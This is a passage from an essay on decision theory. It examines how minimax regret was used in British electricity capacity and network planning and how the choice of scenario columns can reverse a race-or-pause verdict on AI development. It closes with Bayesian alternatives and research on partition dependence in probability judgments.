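Dropping the scenario did not change the minimax regret answer because the capacity it required lay between the two extremes. Under equal weights, every scenario counts, so the answer moved by up to 0.3 GW. All the answers are close together, so in this case the planners would have bought nearly the same amount under either rule. Zachary attributes the closeness partly to the scenarios being spread fairly evenly between the extremes.

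### Why two scenarios fix the amount

The planners' largest regret is in the column with the highest need if they buy very little capacity, and in the column with the lowest need if they buy a great deal. The maximum regret is smallest where these two regrets are equal, so the columns in between have no effect. Zachary proves that two columns determine the answer in this way whenever the costs are convex, which here means that each additional gigawatt prevents less shortage than the one before. The choice between racing and pausing likewise depends only on the highest and lowest gaps.

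Dropping one of the extreme columns does change the answer. In Zachary's simplified model, expected shortages fall exponentially as capacity rises, at a rate λ that is the same in every column. If the best amounts in the two extreme columns are *x*₁ and *x*ₙ, and *d* is the difference between them, his formula for the minimax regret amount can be written as

*x*₁ + (1/λ) ln[(e^(λ*d*) − 1)/(λ*d*)]

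Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 per gigawatt, so that each extra gigawatt cuts expected shortages by 63 percent.

| Best amounts in the listed scenarios | Minimax regret amount |
|---|---|
| 46, 48 and 50 GW | 48.6 GW |
| 46 and 50 GW | 48.6 GW |
| 46, 48 and 49 GW | 47.9 GW |
| 46, 48, 50 and 52 GW | 50.2 GW |

Removing the middle scenario changes nothing, but replacing the highest one with a slightly milder one lowers the purchase by 0.7 GW. Adding a more severe scenario raises it by 1.6 GW. The purchases lie closer to the highest need than to the lowest because, in this example, buying one gigawatt too few has a regret of about £35 million, compared with £18 million for buying one too many.

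Anderson and Zachary extend the result to planners who choose several quantities at once. If there are *n* quantities and the regrets are suitably convex, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The limit doesn't hold for yes-or-no decisions about projects. In an invented example with three projects and five scenarios, removing any single scenario changes the recommendation.

| Scenarios included | Projects chosen |
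|---|---|
| All five | None |
| All except A | X and Y |
| All except B | X, Y and Z |
| All except C | X and Z |
| All except D | Y |
| All except E | Z |

Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces the problem of assigning probabilities with that of choosing extreme scenarios. They presented their analysis to National Grid, which then examined its sensitivities more thoroughly in its 2017 report, and that year's recommendation held up. But in 2021, the expert panel that reviews the reports for the government was still worried that the two deciding scenarios were extreme cases.

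They also suggest a way to let more scenarios affect the result. Planners could sort scenarios into groups, each with a core scenario and some extreme variants, and require every variant to be less likely than its core. They would then apply minimax expected regret to the priors that meet that requirement, so an extreme variant could no longer decide the result alone.

### Gone Green and the transmission network

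The operator also used minimax regret to recommend reinforcements to the transmission network. Reinforcing the network costs money, but if the lines have too little capacity, the operator has to pay to rebalance supply and demand around the congestion. In September 2016 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the operator to review its method. Ofgem was concerned that one scenario, "Gone Green", could produce false positives when combined with minimax regret. The operator might recommend lines too early, or recommend lines that would be underused.

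Suppose a new line costs £100 million and would save £300 million in congestion costs under Gone Green, but only £20 million under each of three other scenarios. The regret from not building is £200 million under Gone Green, and the regret from building is £80 million under each of the other three. Using minimax regret, the operator would therefore recommend building the line, but if it dropped Gone Green, it would recommend against building.

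NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, written in response to Ofgem, accepts that the scenarios with the greatest and least need for new lines determine the results. It also explains that the regret of building an unnecessary line cannot exceed what the line cost, while congestion costs have no such limit and probably rise faster as congestion gets worse. A scenario with severe enough congestion can therefore justify almost any line.

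The operator nevertheless kept the rule, mainly because it did not want to give each scenario a probability. A gas shipper would probably consider a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would, even if both answered honestly. Someone could also change one probability to alter which line the operator recommended, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The operator also thought it inappropriate to assign probabilities to policies that ministers had not yet decided.

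Anderson and Zachary add that planning decisions can greatly affect individual firms' finances, so public bodies want a clear procedure that protects them from accusations of favoritism. Minimax regret also avoids Savage's objection to maximin (for planners, minimizing the worst cost). In a simulation with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, minimax regret cost an average of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimizing the worst cost.

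These are good reasons for a fixed and public procedure, but they don't show that the procedure is neutral. Someone who wants a line built can argue for including a severe scenario without arguing that it is likely. Firms can also influence the outcome by proposing projects. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, minimax regret selects projects X and Y when they are the only options, but only Y when Z is also available. A competitor could eliminate X by proposing Z, even though the planner would not choose Z.

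The operator responded to Ofgem with two safeguards. A committee, with Ofgem as an observer, would review recommendations that were not clear-cut. The operator would also calculate *implied scenario weights*, the probabilities someone would have to assign to the scenarios to support an investment. In the example above, the line is worth building on average only if Gone Green has a probability above 80/280, about 29 percent. A reader who finds that implausible can challenge the recommendation, but only by making the kind of probability judgment the operator wanted to avoid.

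### The proposal to use probabilities

In 2025 NESO published advice on how to choose investments for its future Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). In that note, *CSNP*, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) say that minimax regret is popular because people consider it objective, but that "this objectivity is illusory" because the decision depends crucially on the scenario set, and a scenario can only be in the set or out of it. The three are academics at the University of Edinburgh, and the judgment is theirs, not NESO's. Zachary also co-wrote the earlier criticism, so the note does not independently confirm it.

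Dent and colleagues also reject weighted minimax regret, which multiplies regrets by scenario weights, as Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership do. They see no way to interpret the weights as probabilities and no scientific basis for the rule. They add that, in buying capacity, nothing changes until the weights of the extreme scenarios are low enough that those scenarios stop affecting the result. That is true if both extremes receive the same reduced weight, but with unequal weights the amount bought changes gradually. In the example with best amounts of 46, 48 and 50 GW, halving the weight of the highest scenario lowers the purchase from 48.6 to about 48.3 GW.

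They prefer *robust Bayesian analysis*. Analysts give each scenario a probability and find the option with the lowest expected cost, then repeat the calculation with other plausible probabilities. An option is robust if its expected cost is lowest or close to lowest each time. *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consultancy Frazer-Nash and the same Edinburgh academics, scored four methods against NESO's requirements. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and minimax regret second.

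Palmer and colleagues tested minimax regret and robust Bayesian analysis on data representative of an earlier network assessment, with five possible reinforcements, A to E, and four scenarios. Minimax regret selected all five, with a maximum regret of £1.5 million. The same package had the lowest expected cost for 99.4 percent of the probability combinations tested. When they raised the package's cost in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04 percent, minimax regret dropped reinforcement D. Robust Bayesian analysis also supported dropping D, but only for 57 percent of the combinations, which showed that the choice was close.

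The 0.04 percent figure makes minimax regret look more fragile than it was. The £10 million was small compared with the total cost but more than six times the original maximum regret, so it is unsurprising that the choice changed under both methods. In this test, robust Bayesian analysis had the advantage of showing how often each option came out best. Planners who used minimax regret could learn something similar by publishing the maximum regrets of the leading options.

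In its summary of the project, NESO gives another reason to reconsider the rule. NESO is moving from a range of scenarios to a single planned pathway for the near term. With only one scenario, minimax regret picks the best option for that pathway and provides no protection if the pathway is wrong.

### Fewer scenarios and a risk premium

NESO still uses minimax regret in its advice on generating capacity, but it now handles more of the uncertainty by simulation. In 2025 it departed from precedent by adding a *risk premium*, or extra capacity, to the minimax regret result. It did so again in 2026, when it recommended buying 5.0 GW in the one-year-ahead auction for 2027–28, made up of 4.6 GW from minimax regret and a 0.4 GW premium. For 2030–31, it recommended 41.4 GW in the four-year-ahead auction.

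The Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews NESO's work for the government, supports the premium in its *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) and explains why NESO needed it. As the simulations took over more of the analysis, fewer scenarios and sensitivities remained as columns in the regret table. NESO therefore adjusted the result to keep reliability consistent with the previous year's recommendation.

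The premium may well have been sensible, since the government had repeatedly chosen more security than the official standard required. But minimax regret no longer determined the amount by itself. Dent and colleagues had warned that planners might choose extreme scenarios to obtain "a seemingly reasonable answer". Adding an explicit 0.4 GW premium is more open than adding a severe scenario for the same purpose, because everyone can see how large the adjustment is.

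The Panel of Technical Experts calls the premium ad hoc and wants NESO and the government to adopt a more formal approach. Planners would use probability distributions for demand, power station failures and weather, and keep separate scenarios for major structural changes. The panel also watches for a conflict of interest, because NESO would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but bears none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The panel therefore expects NESO to lean toward caution, but has found no evidence that it has substantially exploited its position.

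### How far the electricity cases apply to AI

The extreme world-states determine the verdict on racing or pausing AI, just as they determine how much electricity capacity to buy. Uncapped congestion costs also resemble an unlimited penalty for human extinction, because either can make one severe world-state outweigh any ordinary loss.

Changing an extreme scenario has a more abrupt effect on the choice between racing and pausing. A planner can buy 47.8 GW instead of 48.0 GW, so a modest change in the scenario usually leads to a modest change in the purchase. With only two acts, the verdict stays the same until their largest regrets are equal, then reverses. Choosing among speeds of development could make the change more gradual, but only if utility varied smoothly with speed. A small slowdown could still cause a large loss if it made a developer lose its lead.

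Electricity planners can also correct many of their mistakes. They buy most of the capacity four years ahead, top it up one year ahead, and review the network every year. A government could likewise reconsider an AI pause each year, although it might not recover a lead lost in the meantime. A developer that raced into an irreversible catastrophe could not correct the error later.

The planners' worst outcomes are also much less severe. Under the official British measure, "loss of load" begins when the operator starts emergency measures, which may be before any customer loses power. The planners have prices for an hour of shortage and a megawatt of capacity, though the Panel of Technical Experts wants both updated because they are more than ten years old. Analysts have no comparable prices for losing control of an AI system or living under a rival's terms, so the utilities in the running example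 are much less reliable than the costs in the electricity tables.

The planners can usually treat the weather as independent of what they buy, but a rival AI developer may respond to a pause. Anderson and Zachary note that even in energy planning, a decision can make the future that suits it more likely, but they leave this complication out of their analysis.

The case for replacing minimax regret with probabilities is also weaker for AI. Dent and colleagues favor robust Bayesian analysis for NESO because they think planners understand the energy system's possible futures well enough, but few people would say that about alignment. When the uncertainty is deeper, Dent and colleagues would keep the same philosophy in principle but might only set limits on the probabilities.

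As with the Laplace rule, the result of trying every combination of probabilities depends on how many columns describe the same possibilities. If an analyst samples the combinations evenly, racing has the higher expected utility in about 47 percent of them in the two-column version of the running example, 43 percent in the four-column version and 17 percent in the six-column version. A finding that pausing was better in 83 percent of cases would therefore reflect the decision to use six columns as well as the evidence.

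## How an analyst can obtain either verdict by choosing the columns

British electricity planners could change their answer by adding or dropping an extreme scenario. An analyst comparing racing with pausing can change the verdict while keeping all six states of the running example. Grouping the states into two columns one way gives a table that favors racing, and grouping them another way gives a table that favors pausing, even though both tables use the same utilities and beliefs.

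### Two columns are enough

Suppose an analyst starts from a list of fine-grained states, gives each a positive weight, and merges states into columns by taking the weighted average of each act's utilities. If there are only two acts and some grouping of the states favors one over the other, then a grouping into at most two columns favors the same act.

To prove this for racing, take any table in which racing wins. Let *h* be its highest gap and *l* its lowest. Racing wins, so *h* + *l* > 0. If the table has only one column, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, keep the column with gap *h* and merge all the others into one. The gap *m* of the merged column is a weighted average of gaps that are all at least *l*, so *m* is at least *l* too. Therefore

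*h* + *m* ≥ *h* + *l* > 0

and racing still wins. The proof for pausing is the same, except that the analyst keeps the column with the lowest gap. In both cases, the analyst isolates the column most favorable to the winning act and dilutes the columns most favorable to the other.

In the running example, weights of one half for each split give each easy state a weight of 1/4 and each hard state a weight of 1/8. The analyst can then produce these two tables:

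| Table | Column | Utility of racing | Utility of pausing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easy, rivals build | 90 | 20 | +70 |
| First | Everything else | 50 | 76.7 | −26.7 |
| Second | Hard, rivals abstain, no warning | 0 | 90 | −90 |
| Second | Everything else | 68.6 | 58.6 | +10 |

In the first table, the maximum regret is 26.7 for racing and 70 for pausing, so the verdict is to race. In the second, it is 90 for racing and 10 for pausing, so the verdict is to pause. Both tables cover every possibility, and in both the expected utility is 60 for racing and 62.5 for pausing.

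The first table addresses whether a pause would needlessly hand the lead to rivals, and the second addresses whether racing would cause an unforeseen catastrophe. Both questions are central to the dispute over pausing, so neither table would look rigged to a casual reader. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy", and he calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Two advocates who each published one of these tables would come close to both, even though they agreed on every utility and probability.

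A short formula shows which columns are worth isolating. Let *w* be the weight of the isolated column, *G* its gap, and *μ* the average gap over all the states, which is −2.5 here. The gaps of the two columns then add up to

[(1 − 2*w*)*G* + *μ*] / (1 − *w*)

so racing wins when (1 − 2*w*)*G* is greater than −*μ*. For "easy, rivals build", the left side is half of 70, or 35, which is far more than the 2.5 required. Even "easy, rivals abstain", where racing is better by only 10 points, is enough: its column has a gap of +10, everything else has a gap of −6.7, and racing wins.

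For a given gap, a less probable state works better because isolating it removes less of racing's advantage from the other column. The analyst needs a smaller gap when the two acts are closer in expected utility. The choice of columns therefore has the most influence when the acts are nearly equal on average, which is also when people are most likely to want a rule to decide between them.

### When no grouping will do

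The analyst cannot always get both verdicts. Suppose two equally weighted states have gaps of +1, which favors racing, and −100, which favors pausing. The analyst can build only two tables from these states. Merging them gives a single gap of −49.5, and keeping them apart gives gaps that sum to −99, so both tables favor pausing. Racing could win only if the analyst left out the second state.

This protection holds only if nobody splits the states further. The gap of +1 might be an average over two finer possibilities, +100 in one tenth of the cases and −10 in the rest. The analyst could then keep the +100 cases in their own column and merge everything else into a second column with a gap of about −57, which would make the verdict to race.

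A finer list of states can make more verdicts available to the analyst but can never remove one, because the analyst can always merge the new states back together. A claim that no grouping favors racing therefore applies only to a particular list of states.

### Rules for the analyst

One safeguard is to require the analyst to publish the most detailed table available. Readers could then see that "everything else" in the first table includes a state where racing is worse by 90 points, and they could regroup the states themselves. This would expose selective grouping, but it wouldn't establish that the published table has the right columns, because its states could be divided further. For example, the six-column table favors pausing, but it favors racing if the analyst separates benign from hostile rivals.

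The two-column result makes a stronger test practical. A reviewer can find out whether any grouping would change the verdict by checking only the one-column table and all the two-column tables. Six states can be divided into two columns in 31 ways. With the weights above, racing wins in 6 of these tables and pausing wins in the other 25, as well as in the one-column table. If all 32 tables had given the same verdict, none of the 203 possible groupings could have reversed it. With twenty states, there are more than 51 trillion groupings but only 524,287 two-column tables, which a computer can check easily.

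The test shows only whether the verdict depends on how the states are grouped, and here it does. The count of 25 out of 31 doesn't measure the strength of the case for pausing, because splitting a state into duplicates would change the count without adding information. The test also requires a weight for every fine state, so a reviewer should repeat it with other plausible weights.

A third safeguard is to require the analyst to state the merging rule and the within-state weights. Without them, nobody could reproduce the −26.7 in the first table. A regulator could also require each merged column to show each act's largest regret, so that the grouping makes no difference. Minimax regret would then favor pausing in both tables, but the verdict would still depend on which fine states the analyst lists.

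A regulator could also let opponents add columns. An advocate of racing might add the hostile rival, and an advocate of pausing could reply with the case in which a slower field would have avoided catastrophe. Those two additions are enough to produce the tie at 100. The exchange would still help find possibilities that the first analyst had missed, but to get a verdict, someone would have to decide which additions were plausible enough to count, or give them different degrees of membership.

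Opponents can also influence the result by adding acts. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an act is the only best one in some state, adding a suitably designed decoy act can make it the minimax regret choice. In the six-column table, suppose utilities could exceed 100 and the decoy were worth 115 when alignment is easy and rivals build, and 0 in every other state. The maximum regrets would be 90 for racing, 95 for pausing and 100 for the decoy, so racing would be the minimax regret choice. Measuring each act's shortfall from the median act instead of the best one blocks this kind of proof. However, when racing and pausing are the only acts, this change halves every gap and leaves the verdict the same, so it does not protect against a biased choice of columns.

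### Mixing racing and pausing

The verdict flips partly because the decision maker has to choose one act or the other. If it can mix them, the calculation that gave a 44 percent share of racing for the six-column table works for any table in which each act is better somewhere:

share of racing = *h* / (*h* + |*l*|)

where *h* is the highest gap, *l* is the lowest, and |*l*| is the size of *l* without its minus sign.

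| Table | Highest gap | Lowest gap | Verdict without mixing | Share of racing with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns (easy or hard) | +40 | −45 | Pause | 47% |
| Four columns | +70 | −60 | Race | 54% |
| Six columns | +70 | −90 | Pause | 44% |
| Seven columns | +100 | −90 | Race | 53% |
| "Easy, rivals build" against everything else | +70 | −26.7 | Race | 72% |
| "Hard, rivals abstain, no warning" against everything else | +10 | −90 | Pause | 10% |

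Across the first four tables, the complete reversals become shifts of 7 to 10 percentage points. Relying on the wrong table also does less damage. Using the 54 percent share from the four-column table gives a maximum regret of about 48 in the six-column table, compared with 90 for choosing racing outright. The lowest possible maximum regret in that table is about 39.

Mixing softens the effect of an innocent change in detail, but it is much less effective against an analyst who wants a particular answer. The last two tables rest on the same beliefs, yet the recommended share of racing is 72 percent with the first and 10 percent with the second. With the one-column table, it is zero, because pausing is slightly better on average.

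The calculation also assumes that a partial race yields proportionate results. That holds on average for a lottery, but not necessarily for developing at half speed. A developer at half speed could lose its entire lead when alignment is easy and rivals build, and could still reach a catastrophe when alignment is hard and no warning comes. Its utilities in those two states would be 20 and 0, with regrets of 70 and 90, so it would have both the worst regret of pausing and the worst regret of racing. Half speed might instead leave enough time to notice the danger and stop, and could then do better than a lottery. The share in the table does not distinguish these cases.

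A government could come closer to a true mixture by licensing some projects and refusing others. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in another if it doesn't. If a planner considers each project separately, minimax regret approves both, because 3 is less than 4. If the planner considers them together, the maximum regret is 8 for approving neither, 6 for approving both and 4 for approving just one, so the rule approves one. Whether the planner gets a mixture therefore depends on which decisions the planner considers together. The example also assumes that the projects' costs add up, which is doubtful for frontier AI because one licensed project could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

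### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to the states and maximizes expected utility, can reasonably say that these safeguards would be unnecessary if the analyst used the probabilities openly. The analyst who built the two opposed tables already had a weight for every state. Under those weights, racing has an expected utility of 60 and pausing 62.5, however the states are grouped, so pausing wins by a small margin. People could then argue about the weights instead of the columns.

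Anderson and Zachary support this reply with a proof. It covers rules that rank at least three acts by a continuous function of their regrets and never move an act up when its regret rises. If changing one act never alters how such a rule ranks two others, the rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost with some set of probabilities. A regret rule of this kind that isn't equivalent to using probabilities must therefore let irrelevant options affect its rankings.

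In one of their examples, minimax regret even selects an act that would not be the best choice under any assignment of probabilities to the scenarios. Three acts have the following costs in three scenarios. The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so the costs are also the regrets.

| Act | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
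| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects x, even though x never has the lowest expected loss. If the probability of scenario A is below 75 percent, z has a lower expected loss than x. If it is 75 percent or higher, y does, because y has no loss in scenario A. A defender of minimax regret can answer that x is a sensible compromise for someone who has no idea of the odds. The problem doesn't arise when racing and pausing are the only options, since each is better in some state and so would be the right choice for someone confident enough of that state.

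A weakness of the Bayesian solution is that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and people's probability judgments also depend on how the possibilities are listed.

### How a list changes the odds people give

Psychologists call this effect *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities are biased toward an equal split among the events they are asked about. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities for the listed events (an *ignorance prior*) and then adjust too little for what they know.

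The bias is weaker when people know the subject better. In one of Fox and Clemen's experiments, business students at Duke University judged how likely recent graduates were to earn salaries in various ranges. Ahn and Ergin (2007) report in *Framing Contingencies* that the students' answers changed a great deal with the number of ranges when the graduates were from Harvard Law School, but much less when they were from the students' own program. American business students' judgments about the closing value of the Jakarta Stock Exchange were also extremely sensitive to the number of ranges.

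Wording alone can suggest a partition. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Equal division gives 50 percent for the first question and about 14 percent for the second. Across three such questions, with 94 participants, 49 percent of answers to the wording that suggested many possibilities matched equal division among them, compared with 19 percent of answers to the wording that suggested two.

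Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online and randomly assigned to one of two wordings. The table shows the average probabilities participants gave, with the probabilities that equal division would give in brackets.

| Event | Two-way wording | Many-way wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% (50%) | 27% (14%) |
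| Michigan wins the scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 28% (50%) | 25% (14%) |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 20% (50%) | 18% (3%) |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 57% (50%) | 67% (71%) |
| A described applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 60% (50%) | 48% (10%) |

All five averages moved in the predicted direction. The weekday question is a useful check because the many-way wording should raise the probability there, and it did. The difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the lacrosse question depended on which statistical test the researchers used. The effects were mostly smaller than in the original studies. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

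The evidence about choices is weaker. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one company's shares rose the most of the 30 in the Dow Jones index. The company was General Motors in the original study and IBM in the replication. In the original study, according to Ding and Feldman, 23 percent of 74 people took the bet with the two-way wording and 11 percent of 70 with the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The original study paid some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed amount. Still, the replication was larger, and it found no evidence that the wording changed what people chose.

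Markets provide some evidence that the bias can affect behavior when money is at stake. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found partition dependence in prices in a two-hour laboratory market and in a weeks-long field experiment on basketball and World Cup soccer. Prices in horse racing and in prediction markets for economic statistics showed a similar pattern, although those were not experiments.

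These studies all concern probabilities, prices and choices among bets. None tested whether the columns of a table influence people who use minimax regret. The studies are relevant here because the Bayesian and the analyst who averages within states both need somebody to supply probabilities.

The four-column table favors racing if the chance of no warning shot, given that alignment is hard, is below two thirds, and pausing if it is above. Someone who is asked only whether a warning will come might start from an estimate of one half. Someone who is given three ways a catastrophe could arrive without warning and one way a warning could come might start from three quarters. If neither adjusted their estimate, the first person's table would favor racing and the second person's would favor pausing.

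#### A model of listed possibilities

Ahn and Ergin turn partition dependence into a theory of choice, which they published in final form in 2010. In their model, a person attaches a weight *ν*(*E*) to each event *E* on a list and divides by the total to get a probability:

probability of *E*ᵢ = *ν*(*E*ᵢ) / Σ *ν*(*E*ⱼ)

The person then maximizes expected utility as usual. If the weight of a combined event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the list makes no difference, and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. If every event has the same weight, the person follows the Laplace rule. Jean d'Alembert made a mistake of this kind in the eighteenth century when he put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3 instead of 3/4. He listed a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no head, and treated the three as equally likely.

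Ahn and Ergin also describe an intermediate case, in which the weight mixes a consistent probability with a constant. Suppose a developer's weight for each column is half the column's probability in the running example, plus one half. The developer maximizes expected utility and merges columns by averaging, as before.

| Columns listed | Probability of easy alignment | Average gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
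| Easy; hard | 50% | −2.5 | Pause |
| Easy, rivals abstain; easy, rivals build; hard | 62.5% | +8.1 | Race |
| All six | 36% | −14.6 | Pause |

Splitting only the easy column raises the probability of easy alignment and changes the choice to racing. If the hard column is also split, that probability falls and the choice changes back. An analyst can therefore influence this developer's choice by deciding which columns to list, even though the developer uses explicit probabilities.

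Economists have extended the idea to people who hold a set of probabilities. Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, lets this set depend on the partition created by the acts being compared, or by the entire menu. Such preferences can violate transitivity, as pairwise comparisons by minimax regret can.

#### Can better questions remove the bias?

The developer in this example has inconsistent beliefs, because the probability of easy alignment should not depend on how finely someone describes it. Asking the developer the same question with several different lists would reveal the inconsistency. The two advocates with opposed tables, however, have the same beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent, so questioning them about probabilities would not remove their disagreement.

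However, finding an inconsistency does not show which answer is right. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people form probability judgments, attributes partition dependence to an initial assumption that all the alternatives are equally likely. This assumption matters less as people draw on more examples. In a simplified version, someone recalls 10 similar cases, 2 of which had the outcome in question, and adds one imaginary case for each alternative. The estimate is 3/12, or 25 percent, with two alternatives and 3/17, or 18 percent, with seven. With 20 such outcomes in 100 cases, the two estimates would be about 21 and 20 percent. People have no earlier transitions to advanced AI to recall, so their judgments about it are likely to stay sensitive to the list of alternatives.

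Careful elicitation can reduce the problem. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a property called *interior additivity* to do this. It models a judged probability as a combination of the support for an event and a prior belief that treats the alternatives equally. If the prior belief contributes the same amount to two judgments, subtracting one from the other cancels it. An interviewer could ask an expert for the chance that alignment takes less than five years and the chance that it takes less than ten, then use the difference to measure the support for five to ten years. This works for quantities with a natural scale, such as years of research. It is harder to apply to whether rivals would build during a pause, because the alternatives have no such order and the interviewer still has to decide what to list.
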